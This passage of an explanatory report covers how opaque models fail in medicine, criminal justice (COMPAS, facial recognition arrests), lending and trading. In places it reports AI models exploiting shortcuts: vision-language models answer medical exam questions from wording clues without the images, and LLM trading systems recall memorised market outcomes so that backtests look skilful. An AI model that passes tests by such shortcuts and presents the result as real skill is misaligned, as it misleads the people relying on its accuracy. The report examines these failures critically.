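Inequality can also enter through a model's inputs. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, miss dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients, according to research cited by Abdelqader and colleagues. A model that uses those readings takes in the errors too. Labels on skin images may also be unreliable, because the dermatologists who assign them are less accurate on darker skin.

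### A sepsis warning at hundreds of hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic, to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment is important. Abdelqader and colleagues report that external validation at a large academic center gave an AUC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, yet it generated alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

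If staff had picked 18% of the patients at random, they would have caught about 18% of those with sepsis. The model caught about 33%, so it was useful, but not very. The number of false alarms depends on how common sepsis is. If 60 of every 1,000 patients had it, the model would flag 180 patients, of whom 20 would have sepsis and 160 would not. A nurse would see eight false alarms for every correct one and might reasonably start to ignore the alarms.

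This result shows a model performing poorly at one center after many hospitals had adopted it, but unlike the studies of drains and ink, it does not identify a cue that misled the model. One possible reason for the poor performance is how the developers defined sepsis in the training data. Developers can use billing codes, formal surveillance criteria, what doctors wrote or the treatment they gave, and Abdelqader and colleagues point out that each definition produces a different model. A model trained to predict treatment may partly learn to predict what doctors already suspect, which would make its warnings less useful to them.

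Other sepsis tools have had mixed results, but some look better, so the Epic result is no reason to dismiss every sepsis model. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, describe one that correctly cleared 98% of patients without sepsis but caught only 26% of those with it. Another caught 90% of patients with sepsis but correctly cleared only 64% of those without it. One study linked a third, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, to a 1.85-hour shorter median time to the first antibiotic order, and to better patient outcomes after adjustment for how ill the patients were. This does not prove that the system caused the improvement, because doctors who respond quickly to warnings may also provide better care in other ways.

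### Models that handle images and text

General-purpose AI models that answer written questions about medical images can also find shortcuts in the text of the questions. GPT-5 and several open models still answered many medical test questions correctly without the images, partly by using clues in the wording. The pneumonia and COVID-19 networks found their shortcuts in the X-rays.

It is unclear how much this matters in a clinic. Doctors do not usually give a model five options to choose from, so it could not exploit familiar combinations of questions and answers in the same way. But the exam scores do not show that the model can read a scan. The doctor's request may also contain hints. If it mentions fever and a cough, a model could suggest pneumonia without using the X-ray, and would often be right. To check for this, researchers would need to pair the same request with different images,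 including some that contradict it.

Training a model specifically for medicine may not make it reliable. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested general-purpose and medically adapted models on chest X-rays, and found that good average accuracy could hide severe failures on particular findings. The labels in the main dataset came from radiology reports and had not been checked against each image, so the researchers repeated their main result on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung. They also gave every demographic group the same mix of findings, so that differences in illness would not look like bias in the models. The study did not test the models without the images, so it does not show whether the failures came from shortcuts. It does show that averages can still conceal dangerous gaps in newer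 models, a problem Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described in 2019.

### How common are these failures?

Nobody knows how many of the medical AI products now in use give correct answers for the wrong reasons. The published cases can't be used to estimate the rate, because researchers tend to investigate models they suspect and datasets they can easily obtain. The hospital, COVID-19 and chest drain studies all used the NIH X-rays, so they are less independent than they seem. Most of the models studied were for research and not used by doctors, although the skin cancer device and the sepsis model were commercial products.

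The evidence that regulators receive does not settle what a model relies on. Abdelqader and colleagues cite an analysis of AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that most were authorised on the basis of retrospective studies at a single site, with little information about the patients, the devices' performance or the ways they might fail. A retrospective study uses existing records, so it cannot show what happens when doctors act on the output. A study at one site also cannot reveal that a model relies on something peculiar to that site. A cleared device may have no hidden flaw, but such a study would probably have missed one.

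Problems may also go unnoticed after deployment, since most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated. Hospitals that do check often compare a model's accuracy across recorded categories such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures linked to image properties that clinical records don't contain. At Mount Sinai, for example, comparing accuracy by age and sex would not have revealed that one department's X-rays were in inverted colors.

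## What lies behind the risk scores and face matches used in criminal justice?

Courts and parole boards in the United States use risk scores to estimate whether police will arrest a person again, and detectives use face search to identify people in photographs. People usually cannot examine the models that count against them. The medical models often relied on cues that their developers had not noticed, such as a chest drain or a surgeon's ink. With risk scores and face matches, people know roughly what goes in, and the problems have more to do with what the output means and how much weight officials give it.

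### What COMPAS predicts

The most disputed risk score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which dates from the 1990s. Its developer, Northpointe, is now called equivant. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the main version uses 137 questions that officials ask people after an arrest, including whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. Each person gets two scores from 1 to 10, one for re-offending in general and one for violent re-offending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores are relative to a reference group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of re-offending.

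Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. Courts later began using it for bail and sentencing, where a wrong score can lead to someone losing their freedom.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a large independent check of the risk score. Its reporters obtained the scores of people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then searched court records for new arrests. The score had some predictive value, with an AUC of about 0.64 using the three risk bands and 0.66 using the ten-point scale. Northpointe's own study had found 0.68 and described anything between 0.60 and 0.70 as low to moderate accuracy. The violence score did worse in one respect, as only 20% of its predictions of violent re-offending proved correct.

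### False alarms and equal scores

ProPublica treated a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of a new arrest within two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488), which are its false positive rates. Among defendants with a new arrest, it had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants as low risk.

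Northpointe replied that a medium or high score was about as likely to be right for black defendants as for white defendants. In ProPublica's data, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with such a score were arrested again. Other critics of ProPublica found that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score re-offended at similar rates whatever their race.

Both sides' figures were correct, because the two kinds of fairness conflict when one group has a higher rate of new arrests than the other. Suppose a tool sorts people into a high band and a low band. In this invented example, 60% of people in the high band and 20% of those in the low band have a new arrest in each group, so the tool is perfectly calibrated.

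| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People with a new arrest | 50 | 40 |
| High band | 75, of whom 45 have a new arrest (60%) | 50, of whom 30 have a new arrest (60%) |
| Low band | 25, of whom 5 have a new arrest (20%) | 50, of whom 10 have a new arrest (20%) |
| High band among people with no new arrest | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Low band among people with a new arrest | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

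Group A has more new arrests, so more of its members belong in the high band. Since 40% of the people in that band have no new arrest, Group A also has more false positives. It has fewer members with no new arrest, so its false positive rate is higher. The tool could lower that rate to 33% only by moving some people with a 60% risk into the low band. A low score would then mean a higher risk in Group A than in Group B.

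Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves the general result with one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group with a new arrest, PPV is the share of people rated as higher risk who have one, FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool rated as low risk. If two groups have the same PPV but a different p, they can't also have the same FPR and FNR. In the Broward data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had given white defendants the same PPV and FNR as black defendants (63% and 28%), their false positive rate under the equation would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for black defendants. The difference in arrests therefore accounts for most of the gap.

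The gap can still do harm. Black and white defendants with high COMPAS scores are nearly equally likely to re-offend, which is what a judge wants to know. But black defendants who did not re-offend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a high score, which matters to a defendant who is not going to re-offend. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical idea, and works through a policy in which a high score leads to a longer sentence. Suppose a medium or high score added a year. Among defendants who would not have re-offended, black defendants would then serve on average about 11 weeks longer than white defendants, at ProPublica's rates.

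ProPublica also reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same sex and similar age, criminal history and later record. The comparison did not account for answers to the questions about family, friends and drugs, so it does not show which answers produced the difference.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data had inflated the two-year re-offending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This finding did not settle the argument. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, but it did affect the positive predictive value (PPV), on which Northpointe's defence relied.

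### A new arrest is not the same as a new crime

Everyone in this argument judged COMPAS by whether police arrested the person again. A new arrest is a flawed proxy label for a new crime, because someone who steals and is not caught is recorded as not re-offending, while an innocent person whom police arrest by mistake is recorded as a re-offender.

Suppose 40 of every 100 people released in each of two districts commit another crime. Police patrol one district heavily and arrest 30 of the 40, but arrest only 15 in the other. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would rate people in the first district as twice as dangerous. It would pass any calibration test, because the test would use the same arrest records.

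The same doubt applies to the dispute about race. The 51% and 39% that make the two kinds of fairness incompatible are arrest rates, and nobody knows how much of the difference comes from crime and how much from policing. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives must have committed crimes without getting caught, and some people who were arrested again must have been innocent. The records also don't show what people in jail would have done if a judge had released them, a gap known as the selective labels problem.

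Arrests for violence are probably a better guide to crime than arrests for drugs or petty theft, because police have less choice about whether to make them. But they are rarer, and when COMPAS predicted them, it was right much less often.

### How much do the extra questions add?

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that a simple model with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that the inputs were age and total number of previous convictions, and that the two models had almost the same racial bias. Dressel and Farid also found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They recruited these people online and gave them short descriptions of real defendants.

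In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant, the developer of COMPAS, denied that the risk score uses 137 inputs. It said that most of the questions assess a person's needs, such as help with housing, and play no part in the score. If so, COMPAS is simpler than its critics assumed, and it is less surprising that a very simple model could match it. But the objection doesn't justify keeping the formula secret.

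The result of comparing COMPAS with untrained people depended on how the test was run. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the comparison and got similar results: people were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and a simple statistical model 68%. But the original participants had learned after every guess whether they were right, which judges almost never do. When the researchers withheld this feedback and asked for predictions of violent crime, which only 11% of defendants were later arrested for, people were right 60% of the time and COMPAS 89%.

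That 89% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that predicted no violence from anyone would score the same. A fairer comparison comes from another dataset, in which 9% of people returned to custody. Lin and colleagues measured what share of the people who returned were in the riskier half of each ranking. A random ranking would put 50% there. When participants saw fuller descriptions, of the sort a court might have, their ranking put 58% there, compared with 74% for an established risk tool. Scores can therefore contain information that people miss, though these participants were members of the public, and field studies of judges who receive scores address a separate question.

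These results favour using some statistical tool but give little reason to prefer a secret one. A defendant could easily check a published rule based on age and convictions. The rule would also show that much of the score depends on age. In ProPublica's data, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for criminal history and other factors. A judge who sees youth as a reason for leniency needs to know that the score counts it against the defendant.

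### Scores that the accused cannot check

The leading American case on secret risk scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and his report included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The trial judge told him the tool had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

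Loomis argued that he had a right to an accurate sentence and could not challenge a score without knowing how the tool weighed his answers. The court disagreed because he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as 12 previous arrests, and argue that other facts made the score misleading. The judge had seen no more of the tool than Loomis had.

This deals with errors in the answers but not in the formula. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Wisconsin had not tested the tool on its own population.

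The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Reports must also warn judges that the weights are secret, that no Wisconsin study has validated the tool, that some studies suggest it may rate minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often, and that it needs regular updating. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records.

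A defendant would probably struggle to show that a judge had broken these conditions. The trial judge said that he would have passed the same sentence without the score, and nobody can test that. His stated reasons may also have overlapped. He cited both Loomis's history on supervision and his risk score, but the COMPAS questions covered how often Loomis had gone back into custody while on parole and how often police had arrested or charged him while on probation. If those answers raised the score, the judge counted the same history twice, and a warning that the weights are secret would not have prevented it.

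*When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), an opinion piece in The New York Times, reports that a New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez in 2016 because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found an error in one of the inputs, but without knowing the model's weights he couldn't show how much it had changed his score, and nobody corrected the error. He went back to the board in 2017 with the same score and won release, perhaps months later than he should have.

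Equivant's point about unused questions also affects how many people's scores a typing mistake could change. If clerks mistyped 1% of answers, most people would have a mistake somewhere on the form, but if the score used only 21 of the items, only about one in five would have a mistake that could affect it. Someone like Rodríguez needs to know whether a mistake on his form could have affected his score, and only Equivant can tell him.

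New York's parole decisions also show that a low risk score does not guarantee release. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* reviewed 168 transcripts of hearings that ended in denial, and in 85% of them the prisoner had low COMPAS scores for violence and arrest. The sample included only denials, so it does not show whether a high score hurts a prisoner's chances more than a low score helps them.

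Companies defend secrecy as protection from competitors. The opinion piece on Rodríguez proposes a compromise that civil courts already use, where the company shows its formula to the other side's lawyers under a confidentiality order. It cites the case of Billy Ray Johnson, a California man who received a life sentence partly because of a program that analyses traces of DNA. His lawyer offered to accept such an order, but the court still refused to make the developer disclose the code. A confidentiality order would help a defendant when the tool is secret, but not much if the tool is also too complex for anyone to follow.

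American states differ widely in how they use risk scores. By 2016, Kentucky required judges to consider them at sentencing, while other states only permitted it. Wisconsin's court said a score must not decide a case alone, but a recent Louisiana law lets a risk score called TIGER prevent a prisoner from getting parole on its own. ProPublica reports that TIGER has blocked early release for thousands of prisoners.

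TIGER relies on facts that cannot change, such as criminal history, and ignores what prisoners have done to rehabilitate themselves. Pearl Wise, a former member of the parole board, told WWNO (2025), a New Orleans radio station, that prisoners "deserve that opportunity to show they've changed". Her objection would still apply even if TIGER predicted new arrests well on average. A parole board exists largely to judge whether a person has changed, and a score that leaves out everything since the conviction can't help with that. The pneumonia model had a similar flaw, because it estimated the risk of death in hospital when doctors needed the risk at home.

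### How face search picks a candidate

Face search starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera. The program turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the numbers for every face in a database, and ranks those faces by similarity. An investigator looks through the top candidates and may choose one to pursue.

If the culprit isn't in the database, the ranking still has someone at the top, an innocent person who looks like the culprit. A minimum similarity score removes weak candidates but not close lookalikes, and larger databases contain more of them. Florida police share a database of about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driver's license photos that 221 agencies can search, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. If one photo in a million showed a stranger who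 closely resembled the suspect, a search of those 40 million photos would find about 40 lookalikes.

An "85% match" measures how similar two face images are, not the chance that the police have the right person. That chance also depends on whether the culprit was in the database, how many other people look like him, and what else connects the candidate to the crime.

Police often check the candidate by showing a witness a photo lineup, but the match biases the lineup. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in a lawsuit that Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* quotes, explains that a false match will resemble the real culprit by design. Police fill the other places with people who look like the candidate, not necessarily like the culprit, so a witness who remembers the culprit well will tend to pick the candidate. The software and the witness both chose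 him because he looked like the culprit, so the lineup adds much less than independent evidence would.

### Arrests on a false match

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, unknowingly bought a stolen car from a stranger he had met in a grocery store parking lot. Investigators ran footage from the parking lot through face search, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. Reason magazine found only one other investigative step, a photo lineup shown to the buyer and his brother. Police held Richardson for 33 days in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

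Robert Dillon lived more than 300 miles from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach where a man had tried to lure a child away. An investigator at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy footage of the suspect through facial recognition software, which suggested Dillon. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that he told the police where he had been, and that the match was their key evidence against his alibi. Prosecutors later cleared him. The ACLU sued on his behalf in June 2026 and counted at least 15 people, including Dillon and Richardson, whom police had arrested since 2019 after a false match.

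A Biometric Update article reports that Jacksonville officers arrested a supermarket manager after a sex offender, posing as someone else on a dating app, sent an undercover officer two photographs copied from the manager's Facebook page. The software may have identified the face correctly, since the photographs did show the manager. The mistake was to assume that the person in them had sent them, so better face recognition would not have prevented the arrest. The same article mentions that police obtained a warrant for a Tennessee woman in a state she had never visited.

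Police say a match is only a lead. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office said it would be wrong to assume that face search had been "the deciding factor" in Richardson's arrest. Speaking about Dillon's case, Sheriff T.K. Waters said he would throw a detective out of his office for offering a match alone as grounds for arrest. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the shared database, says that results are "never 'matches'" and that arrests without further investigation show "a people problem".

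They have a point, since a detective who had checked Richardson's time cards would have had strong reason to doubt the match. But police were already required to investigate further when these arrests happened, and a detective can technically meet that requirement with a lineup without getting much new evidence. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks the technology is too dangerous for police to use at all. The ACLU's count can't settle whether he is right, because some false matches never come to light and the count doesn't include how many searches police made or how many led them to the right person.

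In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit against a detective, Ryan Kilmer, over an arrest allegedly based on a face match alone. Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests that rest on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, for now, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law.

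Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided whether Osorio's account is true. Meredith saw good reason to think that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge who signs a warrant is also meant to catch the model's mistakes, but can't do so without knowing that a model was involved. The ruling concerned an uncorroborated match, so it does not settle whether a lineup built around the match, like the one in Richardson's case, would count as corroboration.

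## What goes wrong with unexplained models in lending and trading?

American lenders must tell applicants why they were refused credit, whereas Eric Loomis never learned how COMPAS had weighed his answers. This duty applies even when a lender's model is opaque, and the reasons lenders give can be arbitrary. Traders don't have to explain their decisions. In trading, a strategy can look profitable on past prices for reasons that won't last, and a faulty program can lose a huge amount of money before anyone looks at it.

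### From credit file to refusal letter

A credit model estimates an applicant's chance of failing to repay, and the lender refuses people whose estimated risk is too high. The traditional design is a scorecard, which awards points for each fact in the file and adds them up. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points for each fact with some reference and reports the largest shortfalls. In this invented scorecard, an applicant needs 100 points and gets 55.

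| Input | Applicant | Average customer | Best possible | Shortfall against average | Shortfall against best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 70 | 15 | 60 |
| Card balances | 15 | 45 | 55 | 30 | 40 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 48 | 50 | 18 | 20 |

If the lender compares the applicant with the average customer, card balances are the main problem and the short credit history ranks last, but the short history ranks first if the comparison is with the best possible score. Both comparisons are reasonable. Anyone can read this scorecard, but the reasons in the letter still depend on which comparison the lender chose.

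Many lenders now use models that don't assign points to each input as a scorecard does. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 financial firms, found that the most common type was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Of the firms using AI, 64% relied on Shapley values to explain such models. This method starts from the average prediction, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. It then averages each input's changes over every possible order.

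Problems arise when inputs move together. Suppose that in a lender's records, the share of their card limits that people use always rises and falls with their total card debt. Three models could then fit the records equally well. In the table, each input is 0 for an average customer and 1 for our applicant, and the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 15%.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
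| Log-odds of default | −4 + 2 × share used + 1.5 × missed payments | −4 + 2 × debt + 1.5 × missed payments | −4 + share used + debt + 1.5 × missed payments |
| Applicant's risk | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Main reason for refusal | Share of limits used | Total card debt | Missed payments |
| Risk if a card company raises the applicant's limit, so that the share used becomes average | 8% | 38% | 18% |

All three models refuse the applicant and agree on everyone else in the records. Training is therefore underspecified, and chance may decide which model the lender gets. Yet the refusal letters differ, and so does the advice that would help the applicant. A higher card limit would lead Model A to approve the application, but not the other two.

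The explanation method adds a second arbitrary choice, because Shapley values come in more than one version. One version changes each input as if it could move on its own, and for Model A it gives 2 to the share used, 0 to debt and 1.5 to missed payments. Another accounts for the fact that the share used can be worked out from the debt, so it splits the 2 equally between the share used and debt. Missed payments then become the main reason, and debt gets 1 even though Model A doesn't use it.

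Real inputs are rarely perfectly correlated, so the differences would usually be smaller. A lender can also group related inputs. "Card borrowing" would then be the main reason under all three models, but the letter would no longer tell the applicant whether a higher limit would help. Specific reasons also help people find mistakes. A 2013 Federal Trade Commission study found that 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to make borrowing more expensive. If our applicant's missed payments were such an error, correcting it would cut the risk to 12% and all three models would approve the application, but only Model C's letter would list missed payments first.

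### Neutral inputs that carry a protected trait

American lenders cannot legally consider an applicant's sex, race or marital status, but a model can often infer such traits from other inputs, as Amazon's hiring tool could infer gender. Suppose eleven lawful inputs, such as occupation and spending patterns, each indicate a person's sex correctly 65% of the time. If the inputs are independent, a majority vote among them is right 85% of the time. A model can use this information without explicitly taking a vote. If women had a higher default rate in the records, the model could lower the score for each input that is more common among women.

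More often, inputs that are relevant to repayment also reflect past discrimination. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) gives the example of payday loans, small and expensive loans that people with little access to banks often use. Payday lenders do not usually report repayments to credit bureaus, but unpaid loans often appear on credit reports. If 80 of 100 borrowers repay, their files may show the 20 defaults and none of the repayments. A model trained on those files has accurate data on defaults but poor data on which borrowers are reliable.

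Alternative data, such as utility bills and web-browsing history, could help people with no credit history, though it also gives a model more stand-ins for protected traits. Goldman Sachs tried using past purchases from Apple to assess some applicants it would otherwise have refused, but stopped after finding that the data did not improve accuracy.

### The Apple Card

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. In November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He suspected a "black box" algorithm, and a customer service agent could not explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days Goldman Sachs raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

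The New York regulator investigated and found no unlawful discrimination. Its analysts ran a regression on nearly 400,000 applications from New York and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Goldman Sachs could also name the factors, such as income, debt and missed payments, behind its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator. Many couples believed that sharing finances entitled them to equal terms, but their credit files differed. Only one spouse might be named on the mortgage, or one might have several cards and the other only one.

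Goldman Sachs could explain its credit decisions, but its customers could not see how it made them. The law required the bank to give reasons for refusing credit but not for setting a low limit. Customers also had to wait six months to appeal, a rule the bank dropped after the complaints. The regulator concluded that the lack of transparency had caused confusion that the bank could have reduced.

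The finding is strong on whether the bank treated similar applicants alike, but it can't show that the characteristics used to compare them were fair. If couples more often put the husband's name on the mortgage, wives will have thinner credit files, and the regression will count their resulting lower credit limits as a difference in creditworthiness. The regulator acknowledged that lawful scoring can perpetuate inequality in this way. The factors the bank named also tend to be correlated, so they show that it had a lawful explanation for each decision, but other explanations might have fitted equally well.

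### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

A trading firm tests a strategy with a backtest, which calculates what the strategy would have earned on past prices. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, which divides the strategy's average return above that of a safe investment by how much the returns vary. A ratio above 1 over several years generally counts as good.

A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0, but its measured ratio will differ from 0 by luck, with a standard deviation of about 1/√T over T years, or 0.45 over five years. One worthless strategy will seldom look good, but if a firm tries many and keeps the best, luck alone produces impressive results.

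| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best ratio over one year | Expected best ratio over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

If returns vary by 10% a year, the best of 1,000 worthless strategies will seem to have beaten a safe investment by about 14% a year for five years. Its expected advantage next year is zero. After testing only 55 worthless strategies, a firm is more likely than not to have found one with a five-year Sharpe ratio above 1. Choosing a strategy because it fits accidents of past prices is called backtest overfitting. These figures assume that the strategies are independent. A thousand variations on one idea would produce a smaller but still considerable effect.

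A firm can test its winning strategy on years of data it has set aside, but this works only once. If the strategy fails and the firm adjusts it and tests it on the same years again, those years become part of the search. The firm must also split the data by date. A model trained on Monday's and Wednesday's prices will predict Tuesday's more easily than a trader could, because on Tuesday the trader doesn't have Wednesday's prices. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on language models that trade, warns that a model that looks strong on randomly split data can do much worse when the data is split by date.

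The chest drain in the medical studies had a real connection with collapsed lungs, but an overfitted trading strategy may rest on no connection at all. Reading the strategy's rules can expose an absurd one, but people are good at inventing stories to fit a profitable rule. Opaque models make the problem worse mainly because an automated search can go through thousands of rules without anyone counting them, and a sceptic needs to know how many were tried.

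### Models that remember the market

A backtest can also go wrong by using information that nobody had at the time, a mistake called look-ahead error. Researchers can keep later data out of the inputs, but a large language model may have absorbed it during training. For example, a model trained in 2024 may already have learned how shares moved in 2018. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call this parametric look-ahead bias, because the information is in the model's parameters.

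*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) measures lookahead bias with a simple test. The researchers gave the model Llama 3.3 a company's name, stock market ticker and a date, but no news, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could also answer "unknown". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a $765 million government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318% that day. Across companies, the model often answered "up" or "down" for dates before its training data ended in December 2023, but almost never for later dates.

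They then had the model judge from news headlines whether a share would rise. Each step up in its rating, such as from neutral to positive, went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. This effect was 0.067 points larger, or about a third, where the model's willingness to answer without the news was one standard deviation higher. The extra effect disappeared in 2024, after the training data ended, as expected if the model had been remembering results, although one year is a short test. The answers it gave without the headline also predicted returns. Someone who asked the model about Kodak's loan and was told "good news" would have seen a sensible reason for the forecast, but would have had no way to tell that the model might be remembering the result.

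Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that when a model has already seen the outcomes, a test on those years can't distinguish skill from memory, because both can produce the same forecasts. They found that models could recall exact economic and financial values from before their training cutoff. Telling the models to respect a historical date did not prevent this, and neither did hiding company names.

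The effect on apparent profits can be large. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading systems, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared two six-month periods in which the market rose by similar amounts, 13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024. The systems' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, so a 40% return would have fallen to between 11% and 20%. Their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

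Two further experiments support memory as the explanation. When the researchers altered the prices, news or company figures given to the systems, 69% to 82% of predictions stayed the same. They also trained two smaller models on data that included the test period. One improved from 52% to 72% on that period, while its accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. The paper's conclusion that such systems are only "regurgitating history" goes too far, though. Returns fell by half or more but did not vanish, and two periods with the same market rise can differ in other ways. Some unchanged predictions may also have been reasonable.

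Researchers have tried two remedies. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* weakens the influence of memorised outcomes when the model answers. Across eleven models, this raised the correlation between their rankings in the backtest and after the cutoff from 0.78 to 0.85. Since the uncorrected figure was already high, memory seems to have distorted the size of the profits more than how the models ranked. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains models from scratch on text up to a chosen year, and confirms that later text becomes steadily harder for them to predict. That gives a cleaner test, but training from scratch is expensive, and a firm may want to trade with a much larger model than it can test this way.

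### Losses before anyone can look

The two best-known trading breakdowns were failures of ordinary automated software. Engineers could read both programs, and neither had learned its rules from data. The breakdowns still show how little a later review can do.

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had copied new code to seven of the firm's eight servers. On the eighth, a setting used by the new code activated an old program that Knight had stopped using years before. That program kept sending orders because it could no longer detect that they had been filled. Knight made about 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to all eight. Before the market opened, the system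 had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them.

Even if each of those trades had come with a clear explanation that a person could check in ten seconds, checking them all would have taken more than five years of full-time work. Knight needed a limit that blocked the orders, or a quick way to shut the program down.

American regulators traced the flash crash of 6 May 2010 to an investment company's program for selling 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but much of that afternoon's volume came from fast automated traders passing contracts to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The program sold faster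 in response, as if this volume were demand. Although a person had written the program's rule, it failed in the same way as a learned shortcut.

The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. The futures market began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading. The exchange disputed that one seller was to blame, and a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day. Whatever the cause, the automatic pause took effect faster than people could have worked it out.

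Banks may be poorly prepared to stop a faulty model. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in which 42% had no defined "kill switch" for models that cross preset limits. SAS and Microsoft helped produce the survey, and both sell AI products to banks, so they have an interest in the problem looking serious.

### Models that trade alike

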